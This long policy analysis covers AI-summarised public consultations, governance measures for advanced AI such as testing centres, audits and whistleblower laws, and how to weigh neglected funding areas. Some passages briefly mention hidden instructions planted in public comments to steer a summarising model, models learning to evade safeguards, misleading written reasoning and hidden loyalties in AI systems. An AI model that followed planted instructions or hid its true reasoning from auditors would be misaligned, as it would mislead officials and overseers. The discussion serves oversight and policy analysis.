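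AI summaries can misrepresent public comments without anyone intending it. Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses on healthcare in three languages. The summary puts Spanish speakers' worries about care for undocumented residents under "access and affordability", and it presents a real split between rural clinics and urban hospitals as agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Lazar and Manuali warn that participants might also try to steer a summary by hiding instructions to the model in their comments.

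Tessler and colleagues tested for bias in the British assembly and found no significant evidence that one-sided statements moved groups toward the side they favoured. This is reassuring, but the researchers wanted a fair result, so the finding doesn't show how the system would perform if its organiser didn't want one.

AI summaries of California's consultation with state employees let officials trace recommendations back to individual comments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tracing can expose an invented claim, but officials would still have to look through the other comments to find what the summary left out. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system categorised their contributions and letting them correct the summary before officials see it. Publishing the prompt would also help, because critics could change it and check whether the result stayed the same.

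### When governments ignore the result

Assemblies often fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of their discussions. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Peixoto, 2025) describes how governments thank participants, adopt the recommendations they already liked and drop the rest. It also points out that Americans of both parties broadly support background checks for gun buyers, yet political action has stalled. Another AI-written consensus statement would add little on that issue, because broad agreement already exists.

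The 99 members of Ireland's assembly on abortion made recommendations that shaped a referendum, in which voters overturned the country's ban. Peixoto attributes the assembly's political force to the referendum. By contrast, Farrell and Han (2025) judge in *AI and Democratic Publics* that President Macron's assemblies in France appear to have failed.

Farrell and Han see a more basic problem than inattentive governments. They argue that temporary groups of strangers leave out parties, unions and campaigns, which can bargain over years and hold their members to a deal. They discuss how American patients, doctors and donor families negotiated a new formula for allocating kidneys, a case that Tessler and colleagues also discuss in their 2026 paper. Tessler and colleagues say the negotiation took 20 years and consider the delay its one serious limitation. Farrell and Han, who say it took a decade,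 think the long contact between opposing groups helped them reach a compromise that most could accept. If they are right, a system that produces a statement in seconds may leave out the contact that makes an agreement last.

Peixoto replies that larger deliberations should be harder to ignore, especially if they lead to organised pressure. He suggests that AI could tell participants when a committee is about to vote or which groups might join a campaign. No such system exists at scale, as he acknowledges, and well-funded opponents could use the same tools. If AI makes taking part almost effortless, politicians may also see 100,000 participants as less of a threat at the next election than 5,000 who gave up a weekend.

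### The capacity that institutions lack

Weinberg argues that the technology is ready but public institutions are not. Most lack staff who can evaluate an AI system, so they write loose specifications that suppliers interpret as they like. Their contracts contain unenforceable accountability terms, and agencies waive their audit rights or use them badly. There are international norms for monitoring elections, but no established standard for AI tools used in deliberation.

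Weinberg recommends hiring AI-literate staff, making contract renewal depend on a real audit, and funding open-source platforms so that no supplier can change the rules alone. Independent testers should also check whether AI summaries preserve rare views as well as human summaries do, and systems that fail should be barred from public use. This last proposal seems the most useful because it would give buyers a clear reason to reject a bad product.

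Some checks are inexpensive. In another of Weinberg's examples, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on an immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary omits them. An official who read 300 randomly chosen comments would expect to find about six of the 200, and would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding none. Reading the sample would take 25 hours at five minutes per comment.

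Weinberg doesn't measure how widespread these weaknesses are. Carnegie California, where Weinberg is a scholar, also helps develop Engaged California. A supporter of the technology has little reason to exaggerate how unprepared governments are, though someone who advises governments might have a reason to. The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), as amended in April, would write Engaged California into law from January 2027, give the legislature a role in choosing topics and set reporting requirements.

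### Which harms these tools could reduce

AI-assisted deliberation is most useful for preventing public opinion from being misread, because a representative group that discusses an issue can explain what people want and what they would give up to get it. Open consultations, such as the first phase of California's, are less useful for this because a campaign can still flood them with submissions.

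The tools might also make people less entrenched in their views, since Revel's participants reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a better understanding of those people's reasoning. This would help only those who take part, and campaign chatbots or one-sided assistants would still reach everyone else.

A mediator could worsen homogenisation. If every group in a country uses the same model, the model's blind spots could appear in all their statements, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. On five of the nine questions in the British assembly, separate groups shifted in the same direction. They may all have found the better argument, but the evidence for that would be stronger if mediators built on different models produced similar results. Opinion maps carry less of this risk because participants write the statements themselves.

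A mediator that nobody can audit also adds to the problem of unauditable authority, although participants who can reject its drafts retain some control.

None of these tools restores citizens' bargaining power. Ireland's assembly mattered because a referendum followed. A law requiring a public vote on an assembly's proposals would therefore probably do more than a better mediator, as long as the government still has to obey the result.

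## Governance measures that pay off whenever advanced AI arrives

AI-written comments already reach government agencies, but the loss of citizens' bargaining power depends on AI systems nobody has built yet. A government that prepares for one arrival date may be unready if advanced AI comes sooner, or waste effort if it comes later. Some researchers therefore look for measures that are worth taking on any timeline. The best candidates give legislators and regulators better information and more people who understand AI. These measures cost little by government standards and would be useful even if transformative AI never came. Supporters sometimes confuse being useful on any timeline with being the best use of money and effort, which these measures are not in every case.

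### Harmless, helpful or best

Someone who says that a measure pays off on any timeline could mean any of these things:

- It is harmless, so no scenario leaves the country worse off than if it had done nothing.
- It is helpful, so it does some good in every scenario.
- It is best, so in every scenario it does more good than anything else the same money and effort could achieve.

A government can ignore timelines altogether only if one measure is best in every scenario. Suppose transformative AI could arrive in 2, 8 or 20 years, and a government has the political support for only one of two reforms. Reform P makes AI companies publish their safety policies. It takes 1 year and is worth 4 units. Reform Q builds an expert regulator from scratch. It takes 6 years and is worth 10 units. Either reform is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is ready.

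| Reform | AI in 2 years | AI in 8 years | AI in 20 years | Average at 30/40/30 percent | Average at 70/20/10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

P helps in every scenario but is the best option only if AI arrives in 2 years. Q does no good in that case, though it does no harm in any scenario, leaving aside its cost. Someone who assigns the three dates probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent should choose Q, while someone who assigns them 70, 20 and 10 percent should choose P. P becomes the better choice when the chance that AI takes more than six years falls below 40 percent.

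Both reforms could also do good that has nothing to do with transformative AI. An expert regulator might catch a faulty benefits system, for example. Let *D* be the amount by which Q's everyday benefits exceed P's, and let *q* be the chance that AI takes more than six years. Q is then the better choice when

10*q* + *D* > 4.

For the person who expects AI soon, *q* is 0.3, so *D* has to be more than 1 for Q to be better. If *D* is more than 4, Q is better even for someone who is certain that AI is two years away, and if *D* is below −6, P is better even for someone who is certain that AI is decades off. Between those values, people with different timelines can reasonably disagree. If transformative AI never arrives, the choice depends only on *D*.

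This assumes that the everyday benefits continue after transformative AI arrives. If AI made the new regulator obsolete in year 2, Q would deliver none of them. Everyday benefits are therefore a better argument for reforms that start working soon than for slower ones.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

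- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with major military as well as civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

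The web version of Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The case for building capacity does not depend on it, because pessimists also want competent regulators. The assumption supports the advice to avoid heavy regulation, so someone who rejects it could accept the rest of the argument and still want strict limits today.

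The result depends most on the assumption about lead times. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence may start too late. In the example, a government that put off reform Q for three years would have it ready in year 9, too late for the 8-year scenario. With the scenarios weighted 30/40/30, Q's average value would fall from 7 to 3. Starting early risks wasting money, and Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled.

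### What an option is worth

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of AI systems is dangerous. Strict limits would prevent 100 units of harm if the systems are dangerous, and cost 20 units of lost benefits if they are not. Imposing the limits now is worth

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4.

A government that could wait, recognise the danger reliably and impose limits only when needed would gain 0.2 × 100 = 20. The ability to decide later is worth the difference, 16 units, and the government should give up no more than that to have it.

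Real governments miss dangers, or see them and do nothing. If *u* is the chance that the government notices the danger in time and acts, waiting is worth 20*u*. With these figures, waiting beats immediate limits only when *u* is above 20 percent. Better testing raises *u*, and so does anything that makes politicians willing to act on the results.

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such options. They argue that transformative AI matters so much that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would justify its cost a thousand times over.

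That depends on how much the measure achieves when it works. If a programme costs $84 million and has a 5 percent chance of success, it breaks even only if success is worth $1.68 billion. For the programme to repay its cost a thousand times over, success would have to be worth $1.68 trillion, roughly 5 percent of what the US economy produces in a year. Preventing a pandemic could be worth that much, but a slightly better-informed regulator usually isn't. A measure doesn't necessarily make much difference just because AI as a whole is important.

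The argument also assumes that failed measures do no harm. A measure with a 5 percent chance of helping and a 5 percent chance of doing equal harm has no expected benefit, however little it costs. Winter and Bullock partly deal with this by restricting the claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but the dispute is often about whether a measure meets that condition.

Political capital is scarcer than money. As Winter and Bullock note, only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law, so a push for one AI bill may use up the chance to pass another. The claim that almost any use of money or political capital is justified would support both bills, so it could not help anyone choose between them. A weaker claim is enough to support spending more today, because governments spend far less than the level at which cost would become a serious objection.

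### Reporting, testing, security and hiring

Most of the measures in *Radical Optionality* would give governments better information. Transparency rules make companies publish documents, so academics and journalists can help examine them. Reporting rules make companies give an agency details too sensitive to publish. California and New York already require leading developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

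A US rule proposed under President Biden would have required companies to report their internal safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Some dangers will become known only if an employee reports them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released such a model without warning and without breaking any law. Laws that protect only people who report lawbreaking would not cover an employee who warned about such a release. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves managing those risks. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection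 Act, would cover anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a substantial and specific danger to the public.

Winter and Bullock also want agencies rather than legislatures to decide which AI systems a rule covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have lowered the threshold quickly, while legislators would have needed to pass another bill. The drawback is that unelected officials would decide whom the law covers.

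They want more money for testing by government evaluators and by independent ones such as METR and Apollo Research. They also want detailed federal standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since a government cannot control a model that foreign spies have copied. Companies could follow these standards voluntarily, but the government could make compliance a condition of its grants and contracts.

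They consider hiring the most important measure. They suggest a reserve of private-sector experts to advise the government in an emergency, since AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Hiring resembles reform Q, because a new team needs years to become good at its work. Reporting and whistleblower laws are more like reform P, since they can start working soon after they pass.

### Watney's programme

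In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, announced a team that will fund institutions for governing AI. Its head of public policy, Watney, explains in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that he prefers capable institutions to a master plan because expert advice keeps changing. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers mostly wanted models to train on alignment research, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same research can teach a model to evade safeguards, and a law that enforced the old advice would now be doing harm.

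Watney also expects AI policy to change in bursts. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act soon after the 11 September attacks, and the launch of Sputnik led the United States to create NASA within a year. Legislators who face an AI crisis will probably turn to whatever proposals already exist, so he wants well-tested ones ready, with the legal text written. The PATRIOT Act is also a warning that citizens have little time to deliberate during a crisis, so public debate about these proposals needs to happen beforehand too.

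Besides a well-funded government testing centre, his list includes:

- more capacity in Congress to understand AI and to check how the executive branch uses it
- independent auditors who assess AI systems, including those that companies use only internally
- a reserve of engineers who can get security clearances quickly and move between AI companies and government
- a "frontier capabilities observatory", which would spend heavily on computing power to find out how dangerous the strongest models could be in controlled tests
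- an investigator of AI accidents and near misses, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Congressional capacity affects democratic decisions most directly, because a legislature without its own experts has to trust what agencies and companies tell it. Watney suggests that oversight committees could audit the written reasoning of the executive branch's AI systems using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. A committee might confirm that a system's reasoning never mentioned anyone's party membership, without seeing any classified files. But written reasoning can be misleading, so a clean audit would not prove that the system had behaved properly.

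### The US testing centre

Watney's first choice for funding is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. He sees "essentially no downside" to funding it well, and says a version that could carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year. That figure comes from IFP, a think tank he co-founded.

| Part of the budget | Cost per year |
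|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and tracking AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Management, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | About $32 million |

IFP used the same rate for everyone, about $350,000 per person including overheads, and acknowledges that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The total covers the cost of a list of tasks and doesn't estimate their benefits. A $26 million version would still pay for the basic tests. The other $58 million would pay for broader and more frequent testing, and for more work with industry, intelligence agencies and other countries. This additional work may be worth funding, but it probably does less good per dollar than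 the basic tests.

The centre's budget is far below either amount. IFP puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including a loan from a government technology fund. The rest came from Congress, whose guidance sets aside "up to $10,000,000", according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, so the full $10 million is not guaranteed. IFP calculates that the centre would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does.

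The centre's funding for 2027 is uncertain. The administration requested $27 million. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. In November, Congress was still negotiating the 2027 budget, and stopgap funding was due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

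The centre's leadership and role are unsettled too. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the director resigned in July after three months and that the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily. The government has since changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether the changes in leadership and staff have reduced the centre's capacity and independence.

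Few people oppose the centre openly. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) also calls for Congress to write the centre into law, increase its funding and protect its work from political turnover. This fits Watney's explanation that inertia and low priority have held the centre back.

The benefits for democratic decision-making would be mostly indirect. IFP's plan concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and foreign models. It includes tests for Chinese propaganda, but does not mention testing whether American chatbots give voters the wrong election date. The centre could help more with public decisions made by AI, because its tasks include advising agencies on which systems they can safely use.

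### Auditors and accident investigators

AI companies' safety claims still rest entirely on tests that they run themselves or commission from assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Suppose that a competent auditor misses a serious fault 20 percent of the time. If a company can hire three auditors whose mistakes are independent and publish only the most favourable report, a faulty model gets a clean report

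1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

of the time. If someone else assigned a single auditor, the figure would stay at 20 percent. The Federation proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. A rule that companies must publish every audit they commission would also make it harder to shop for a good result.

Winter and Bullock would have auditors check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. Compliance is easier to audit, because whether the company ran the tests it promised is a matter of fact. Whether the policy is adequate depends partly on how much risk the public should bear, which elected officials should decide.

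Investigators study failures after they happen. The NTSB works out why a plane crashed and recommends changes, but it leaves regulation and punishment to others, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. A similar body for AI could have helped in a case like Robodebt. The Royal Commission reported years after the damage was done, but a standing investigator with the power to demand records could have started as soon as the press reported false debts.

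An investigator can also learn from near misses, such as a chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong polling date but is corrected before the vote. The investigator would depend on companies and agencies to report such incidents, so it would work much better alongside a reporting law. Because it would be useful for systems already in service, it would probably help whenever advanced AI arrives.

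### Slow reforms with unpredictable effects

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder that became Coefficient Giving, agrees that better institutions could help but has given two reasons for focusing on other work. The first is that institutional reform may take longer than advanced AI takes to arrive. The second is that reforms that improve decisions in general are hard to find, because the long-run effects of a change such as a new voting system depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. He prefers to identify specific measures against the largest risks first, and then look for institutional changes that would help society evaluate and adopt them.

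The argument from lead times has limits, as his point about time shows. If AI is two years away, a six-year reform would come too late even if it started today. But some capacity can grow faster. The testing centre already exists and could use a larger budget within a year or two. Watney suggests building new bodies outside government, where hiring is quicker, and moving them inside later if necessary. He would also consider funding two or three rival organisations with the same mission. Both ideas are plausible, though an outside body would lack legal powers until the government took it over.

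Unpredictable effects are a bigger problem for Watney than for Winter and Bullock because he makes a broader claim. He thinks almost every policy goal depends on the same basic capacities, so a government that responds well to cyberattacks will probably also be better at approving new drugs. But capacity can grow while decisions get worse, as happened at Australia's welfare department under Robodebt. Watney would reply that institutions need to be wise as well as capable, meaning able to recognize what they don't know and correct their mistakes. This describes what the department lacked well, but it gives a funder little idea of what to pay for.

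Karnofsky's approach suggests judging a reform more narrowly, by whether it would help someone make a particular important decision. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to the model. Arranging access in advance would meet this test. It would also be quick, and its benefit is clear without a theory of good government.

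### Governments that misuse their capacity

A government that can oversee AI companies well can also pressure them to serve its own ends. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list, although many people in AI governance have favoured them. In a real emergency, a government might need to cut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model. But they think the Pentagon, for example, appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

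Suppose a new capacity produces 10 units of benefit if used well and 50 units of harm if abused. Its average value is positive only if the chance of abuse is below one in six. A measure that creates such a capacity may still be a good bet, but it does harm in some scenarios.

Winter and Bullock reply that some kinds of capacity, including safety testing, help a government protect people much more than they help it threaten them. They also suggest restricting governments to law-following AI systems, which would have to pass tests showing that they refuse illegal orders. This would partly address the danger of coups, provided the tests could detect hidden loyalties.

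Even the benefits of testing depend on who controls it. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, which has 120 days to report. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders who cannot read a framework cannot tell whether officials are applying it fairly, so Watney's claim that a better-funded testing centre has essentially no downside is a little too strong.

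Giving Congress more technical staff would carry less risk, because the staff could question agencies but not give orders to companies. Whistleblower protection is also hard to abuse if employees can report to Congress as well as to an agency the president controls. A government that expands its testing centre should strengthen these checks at the same time.

### Delay that suits industry

A strategy that avoids burdensome rules for now suits AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported a larger role for the US testing centre. Winter and Bullock treat this as a hopeful sign, but a sceptic might say that companies support measures that put little burden on them. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House's plan with six leading developers may also let industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

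Winter and Bullock do not think self-regulation would be enough. An industry body cannot force a company to obey a voluntary standard when billions of dollars are at stake, and even under the best-known proposals for private regulators, a capable government office would have to supervise those regulators. Bullock (2026) adds that companies also have reason to want competent regulators, because an unprepared government is more likely to pass clumsy rules if the public suddenly demands action.

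These replies show that the measures could benefit both companies and the public, but not that governments will ever adopt stricter rules, and lobbying could make it harder for them to do so. In the earlier example, waiting is worth 12 units if the government has a 60 percent chance of noticing the danger and acting. If lobbying cuts that chance to 15 percent, waiting is worth 3 units, less than the 4 units from imposing limits immediately.

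Legislators can reduce this danger by deciding some things in advance. Winter and Bullock support "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. A law could say that once government testers find that a model can carry out a major cyberattack on its own, its developer must meet a fixed security standard before releasing it. The developer would have a strong reason to dispute the test, so the testers would need secure funding and independence from the company and the president.

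### Binding limits now

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may think that capacity-building wastes the time they have. The option value example shows why they disagree with Winter and Bullock. If the chance of danger is 50 percent instead of 20, immediate limits are worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 units, and waiting is worth 50*u*. Waiting is then better only if *u*, the government's chance of noticing the danger and acting in time, is above 80 percent, and few people have that much confidence in any government.

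Winter and Bullock doubt that strict rules would work as intended if governments wrote them this early. They cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also think limits on AI in democracies might not reduce the overall danger, because authoritarian countries would continue their research. Both are reasons to assign immediate limits a lower value, though an international agreement could partly address the second.

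Their other argument, made in April 2026, was that a treaty banning frontier AI development, or a moratorium on building data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. That forecast is worth revisiting because candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about AI in the midterms, and WilmerHale expects the issue to top the new Congress's agenda. A ban may still be unlikely, but less drastic limits could have become more realistic.

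Winter and Bullock propose measures that they say even supporters of strict limits should back. They are mostly right, because limits need enforcement. A cap on the most powerful AI systems would achieve little if no agency knew which systems exceeded it. Reporting rules, inspectors and whistleblowers would help agencies find out.

The advice fails when building capacity requires giving up existing limits. Roll Call reported that Obernolte is also leading a bipartisan draft that would make the testing centre permanent, add safety provisions for the most advanced models, and override many state AI laws. Whether that is a good trade depends on which state laws it would remove and how strong the federal rules are. Winter and Bullock themselves oppose overriding state laws before a federal replacement exists, because Congress passes so few laws that the replacement might never come.

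### The measures that hold up

The table compares the main proposals. The times are rough guesses about how long each measure would take to start helping after a legislature approves it.

| Measure | Time before it helps | Use without transformative AI | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Under a year | Exposes dangers in current systems | Someone has to act on the warning |
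| Publishing and reporting rules | About a year | Shows how companies manage current risks | Companies may disclose little of value |
| Technical staff for Congress | 1–2 years | Helps members check agencies' use of AI | Members may ignore their advice |
| Larger testing centre | 1–3 years | Tests systems that agencies want to buy | The president controls it |
| Accident investigator | 2–4 years | Finds causes of failures like Robodebt | It needs power to demand records |
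| Independent audits | 2–4 years | Checks companies' claims | Companies may choose their auditors |
| Agencies define which systems a rule covers | Depends on the rule | Keeps rules up to date | Unelected officials gain power |

Whistleblower protection, reporting rules and technical staff for Congress withstand most of the objections. They can help quickly, have specific purposes, and give a government few new ways to coerce anyone. Because companies find them easy to accept, these measures do less to address the worry about delay, so legislators should add if-then rules where they can define a clear trigger. Records of AI-assisted public decisions and provenance information for recordings are also useful immediately, though neither limits what AI companies can build.

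Accident investigation and independent auditing are good investments if advanced AI is probably more than a few years away. The testing centre is worth expanding on most timelines, but its value depends heavily on its independence, which money alone can't guarantee. Giving agencies more freedom to redefine the rules is harder to justify while elected representatives lack the staff to check how agencies use it.

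## How neglectedness is measured and what it is worth

A funder who likes whistleblower protection, accident investigation and a larger testing centre still has to decide which gets the next million dollars. One common approach is to prefer the most neglected option, meaning the one that currently receives the fewest resources. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a dollar often does more in a small field than in a large one. How much more depends on how quickly the good opportunities run out, and sometimes the larger field is the better choice. Neglectedness is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to fund.

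### Karnofsky's framework and Cotton-Barratt's formula

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Their standard method for comparing problems goes back to Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving (EA Forum, *ITN framework*). He compared problems by importance, tractability (how easily people can make progress on them) and neglectedness. These judgements were informal at first, and it was unclear how to put a number on tractability.

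Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, found a way to do so while studying whether to spend a dollar on research now or a year later. Let *z* be the total that people have spent on a problem so far, and let *p* be the chance that they solve it before the total reaches some much larger amount, *y*. Cotton-Barratt treats the solution as equally likely to come in any doubling of spending between *z* and *y*. An extra dollar then raises the chance of success by

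*k*/*z*, where *k* = *p*/ln(*y*/*z*)

and ln is the natural logarithm. If having the solution a year earlier is worth *B*, the extra dollar is worth *kB*/*z*.

In this formula, *B* is the problem's importance, *k* is its tractability and 1/*z* is its neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce Karnofsky's framework, and he counts the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. This evidence is modest because the 1/*z* follows directly from treating every doubling as equally promising.

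For quick estimates he uses a field's annual spending instead of its total spending. His example is nuclear fusion, with spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as today. Each extra dollar is then worth

0.5 × 1,000/(5 × ln 100) ≈ $22.

If success might take 10,000 times as much spending instead of 100 times, the answer only halves, to $11, because logarithms grow slowly. A tenfold error in the benefit or the annual spending would change the answer tenfold. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability usually matters less than the other factors, unless a problem is impossible or certain to take a very long time.

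### The three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the factors into ratios:

- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply them, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

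Suppose completely solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each percent solved. Suppose also that a 1 percent increase in resources would solve 0.1 percent of the problem, and that the field spends $20 million a year. Another $1 million would then be a 5 percent increase and would do 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 units of good.

80,000 Hours estimates a problem's tractability as the share of it that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) explains that this definition replaced a qualitative score. Doubling resources might remove 10 to 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem, but only 1 percent from a hard one.

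The organisation scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, then adds the scores. If two problems' total scores differ by four points or more, the organisation is reasonably confident about which is better to work on. It treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call.

### What to count

80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by counting annual spending, full-time staff or active supporters, and usually includes only people who are deliberately working on the problem. This can leave out most of the useful work. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, for example, but much of the progress comes from biomedical researchers who are studying something else. Similarly, a reporter who exposes false welfare debts helps keep automated government accountable but wouldn't be counted as AI governance staff. 80,000 Hours accounts for this indirect work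 under tractability, because doubling a small deliberate effort achieves less if other people have already done the easy work.

Any count of the people and money in AI and democracy work also depends on how the analyst defines the problem, and the analyst has to use the same definition to measure importance and neglectedness. If someone measures importance by the value of healthy elections everywhere but counts only staff with "AI" in their job titles, the problem will look far more neglected than it is.

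Dividing a problem into smaller pieces can also mislead. Election security may have plenty of money overall while nobody has a budget for one village. If a dollar does as much good in any village, the missing budget is no reason to start with that one. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

### Why returns have to diminish

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that a lack of existing work is a reason to do more only if each addition achieves less than the one before it. If an agency audits benefit decisions for $500 each, and every audit finds the same number of mistakes on average, its progress is *c* × *R*, where *R* is spending and *c* is a constant. Another dollar achieves *c* whether the agency has done ten audits or ten thousand. In the ratios, tractability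 grows in proportion to *R* while neglectedness shrinks as 1/*R*, so the two cancel and the size of the field makes no difference.

The usual assumption is that returns diminish logarithmically:

progress = *k* ln *R*.

The marginal value of another dollar is the derivative of this, *k*/*R*. Doubling the resources adds *k* ln 2, or 0.693*k*, however large the field is. Tractability is therefore constant at *k*, and the field's size affects marginal value only through neglectedness, 1/*R*.

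If two fields are equally important and tractable, but one has $20 million and the other has $500 million, the next dollar achieves 25 times as much in the smaller field. The advantage is smaller for a large grant, because it uses up some of the smaller field's best opportunities. A $20 million grant doubles the smaller field's funding and adds *k* ln 2 ≈ 0.693*k* of good. In the larger field it adds *k* ln 1.04 ≈ 0.039*k*, so the grant does about 18 times as much good in the smaller one.

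| Grant | Progress in the $20 million field | Progress in the $500 million field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | *k*/20 million | *k*/500 million | 25 |
| $20 million | 0.693*k* | 0.039*k* | 18 |
| $100 million | 1.79*k* | 0.18*k* | 10 |
| $480 million | 3.22*k* | 0.67*k* | 5 |

A funder could put $480 million into the smaller field before the next dollar would do as much good in the larger one. But if the larger field were 25 times as important, the next dollar would do equal good in both from the start. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a 25-fold difference in spending is worth only 2 × log₁₀ 25 = 2.8 points, so the organisation would call this comparison close.

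### How quickly returns diminish

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives evidence that the logarithmic assumption is often about right. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while their resources grew exponentially, as the formula predicts. Drug approvals in the United States followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that this may have other causes.

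In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt explains why the pattern might be common. Many fields contain many separate problems. Some of these are thousands of times harder than others, and the hard ones are not consistently more valuable. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in resources lets them solve about as many more problems as the previous increase did.

Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic approximation to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in new fields it grew with the square root, which flattens more slowly. First-rate contributors are only a rough proxy for progress, as Cotton-Barratt says, but the result matters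 for a field as young as AI and democracy.

We can compare these curves by assuming that the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*R*^*η*, where *R* is the money a field already has and a higher *η* means that returns diminish faster. If two fields share the same curve and one has 25 times the money, the next dollar is 25^*η* times as valuable in the less-funded field.

| Shape of returns | *η* | Advantage of the $20 million field |
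|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | None |
| Curve used for GiveWell | 0.375 | 3.3 times |
| Square root | 0.5 | 5 times |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 25 times |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has used more than one of these curves. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that the funder set *η* at 0.375 when it modelled the returns to funding GiveWell, which recommends charities, but described returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Depending on the curve, the same difference in spending could therefore change the estimated value of additional funding by a factor of 3 or 25, and few young fields have the data to show which curve fits better.

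### A hundredfold range of tractability

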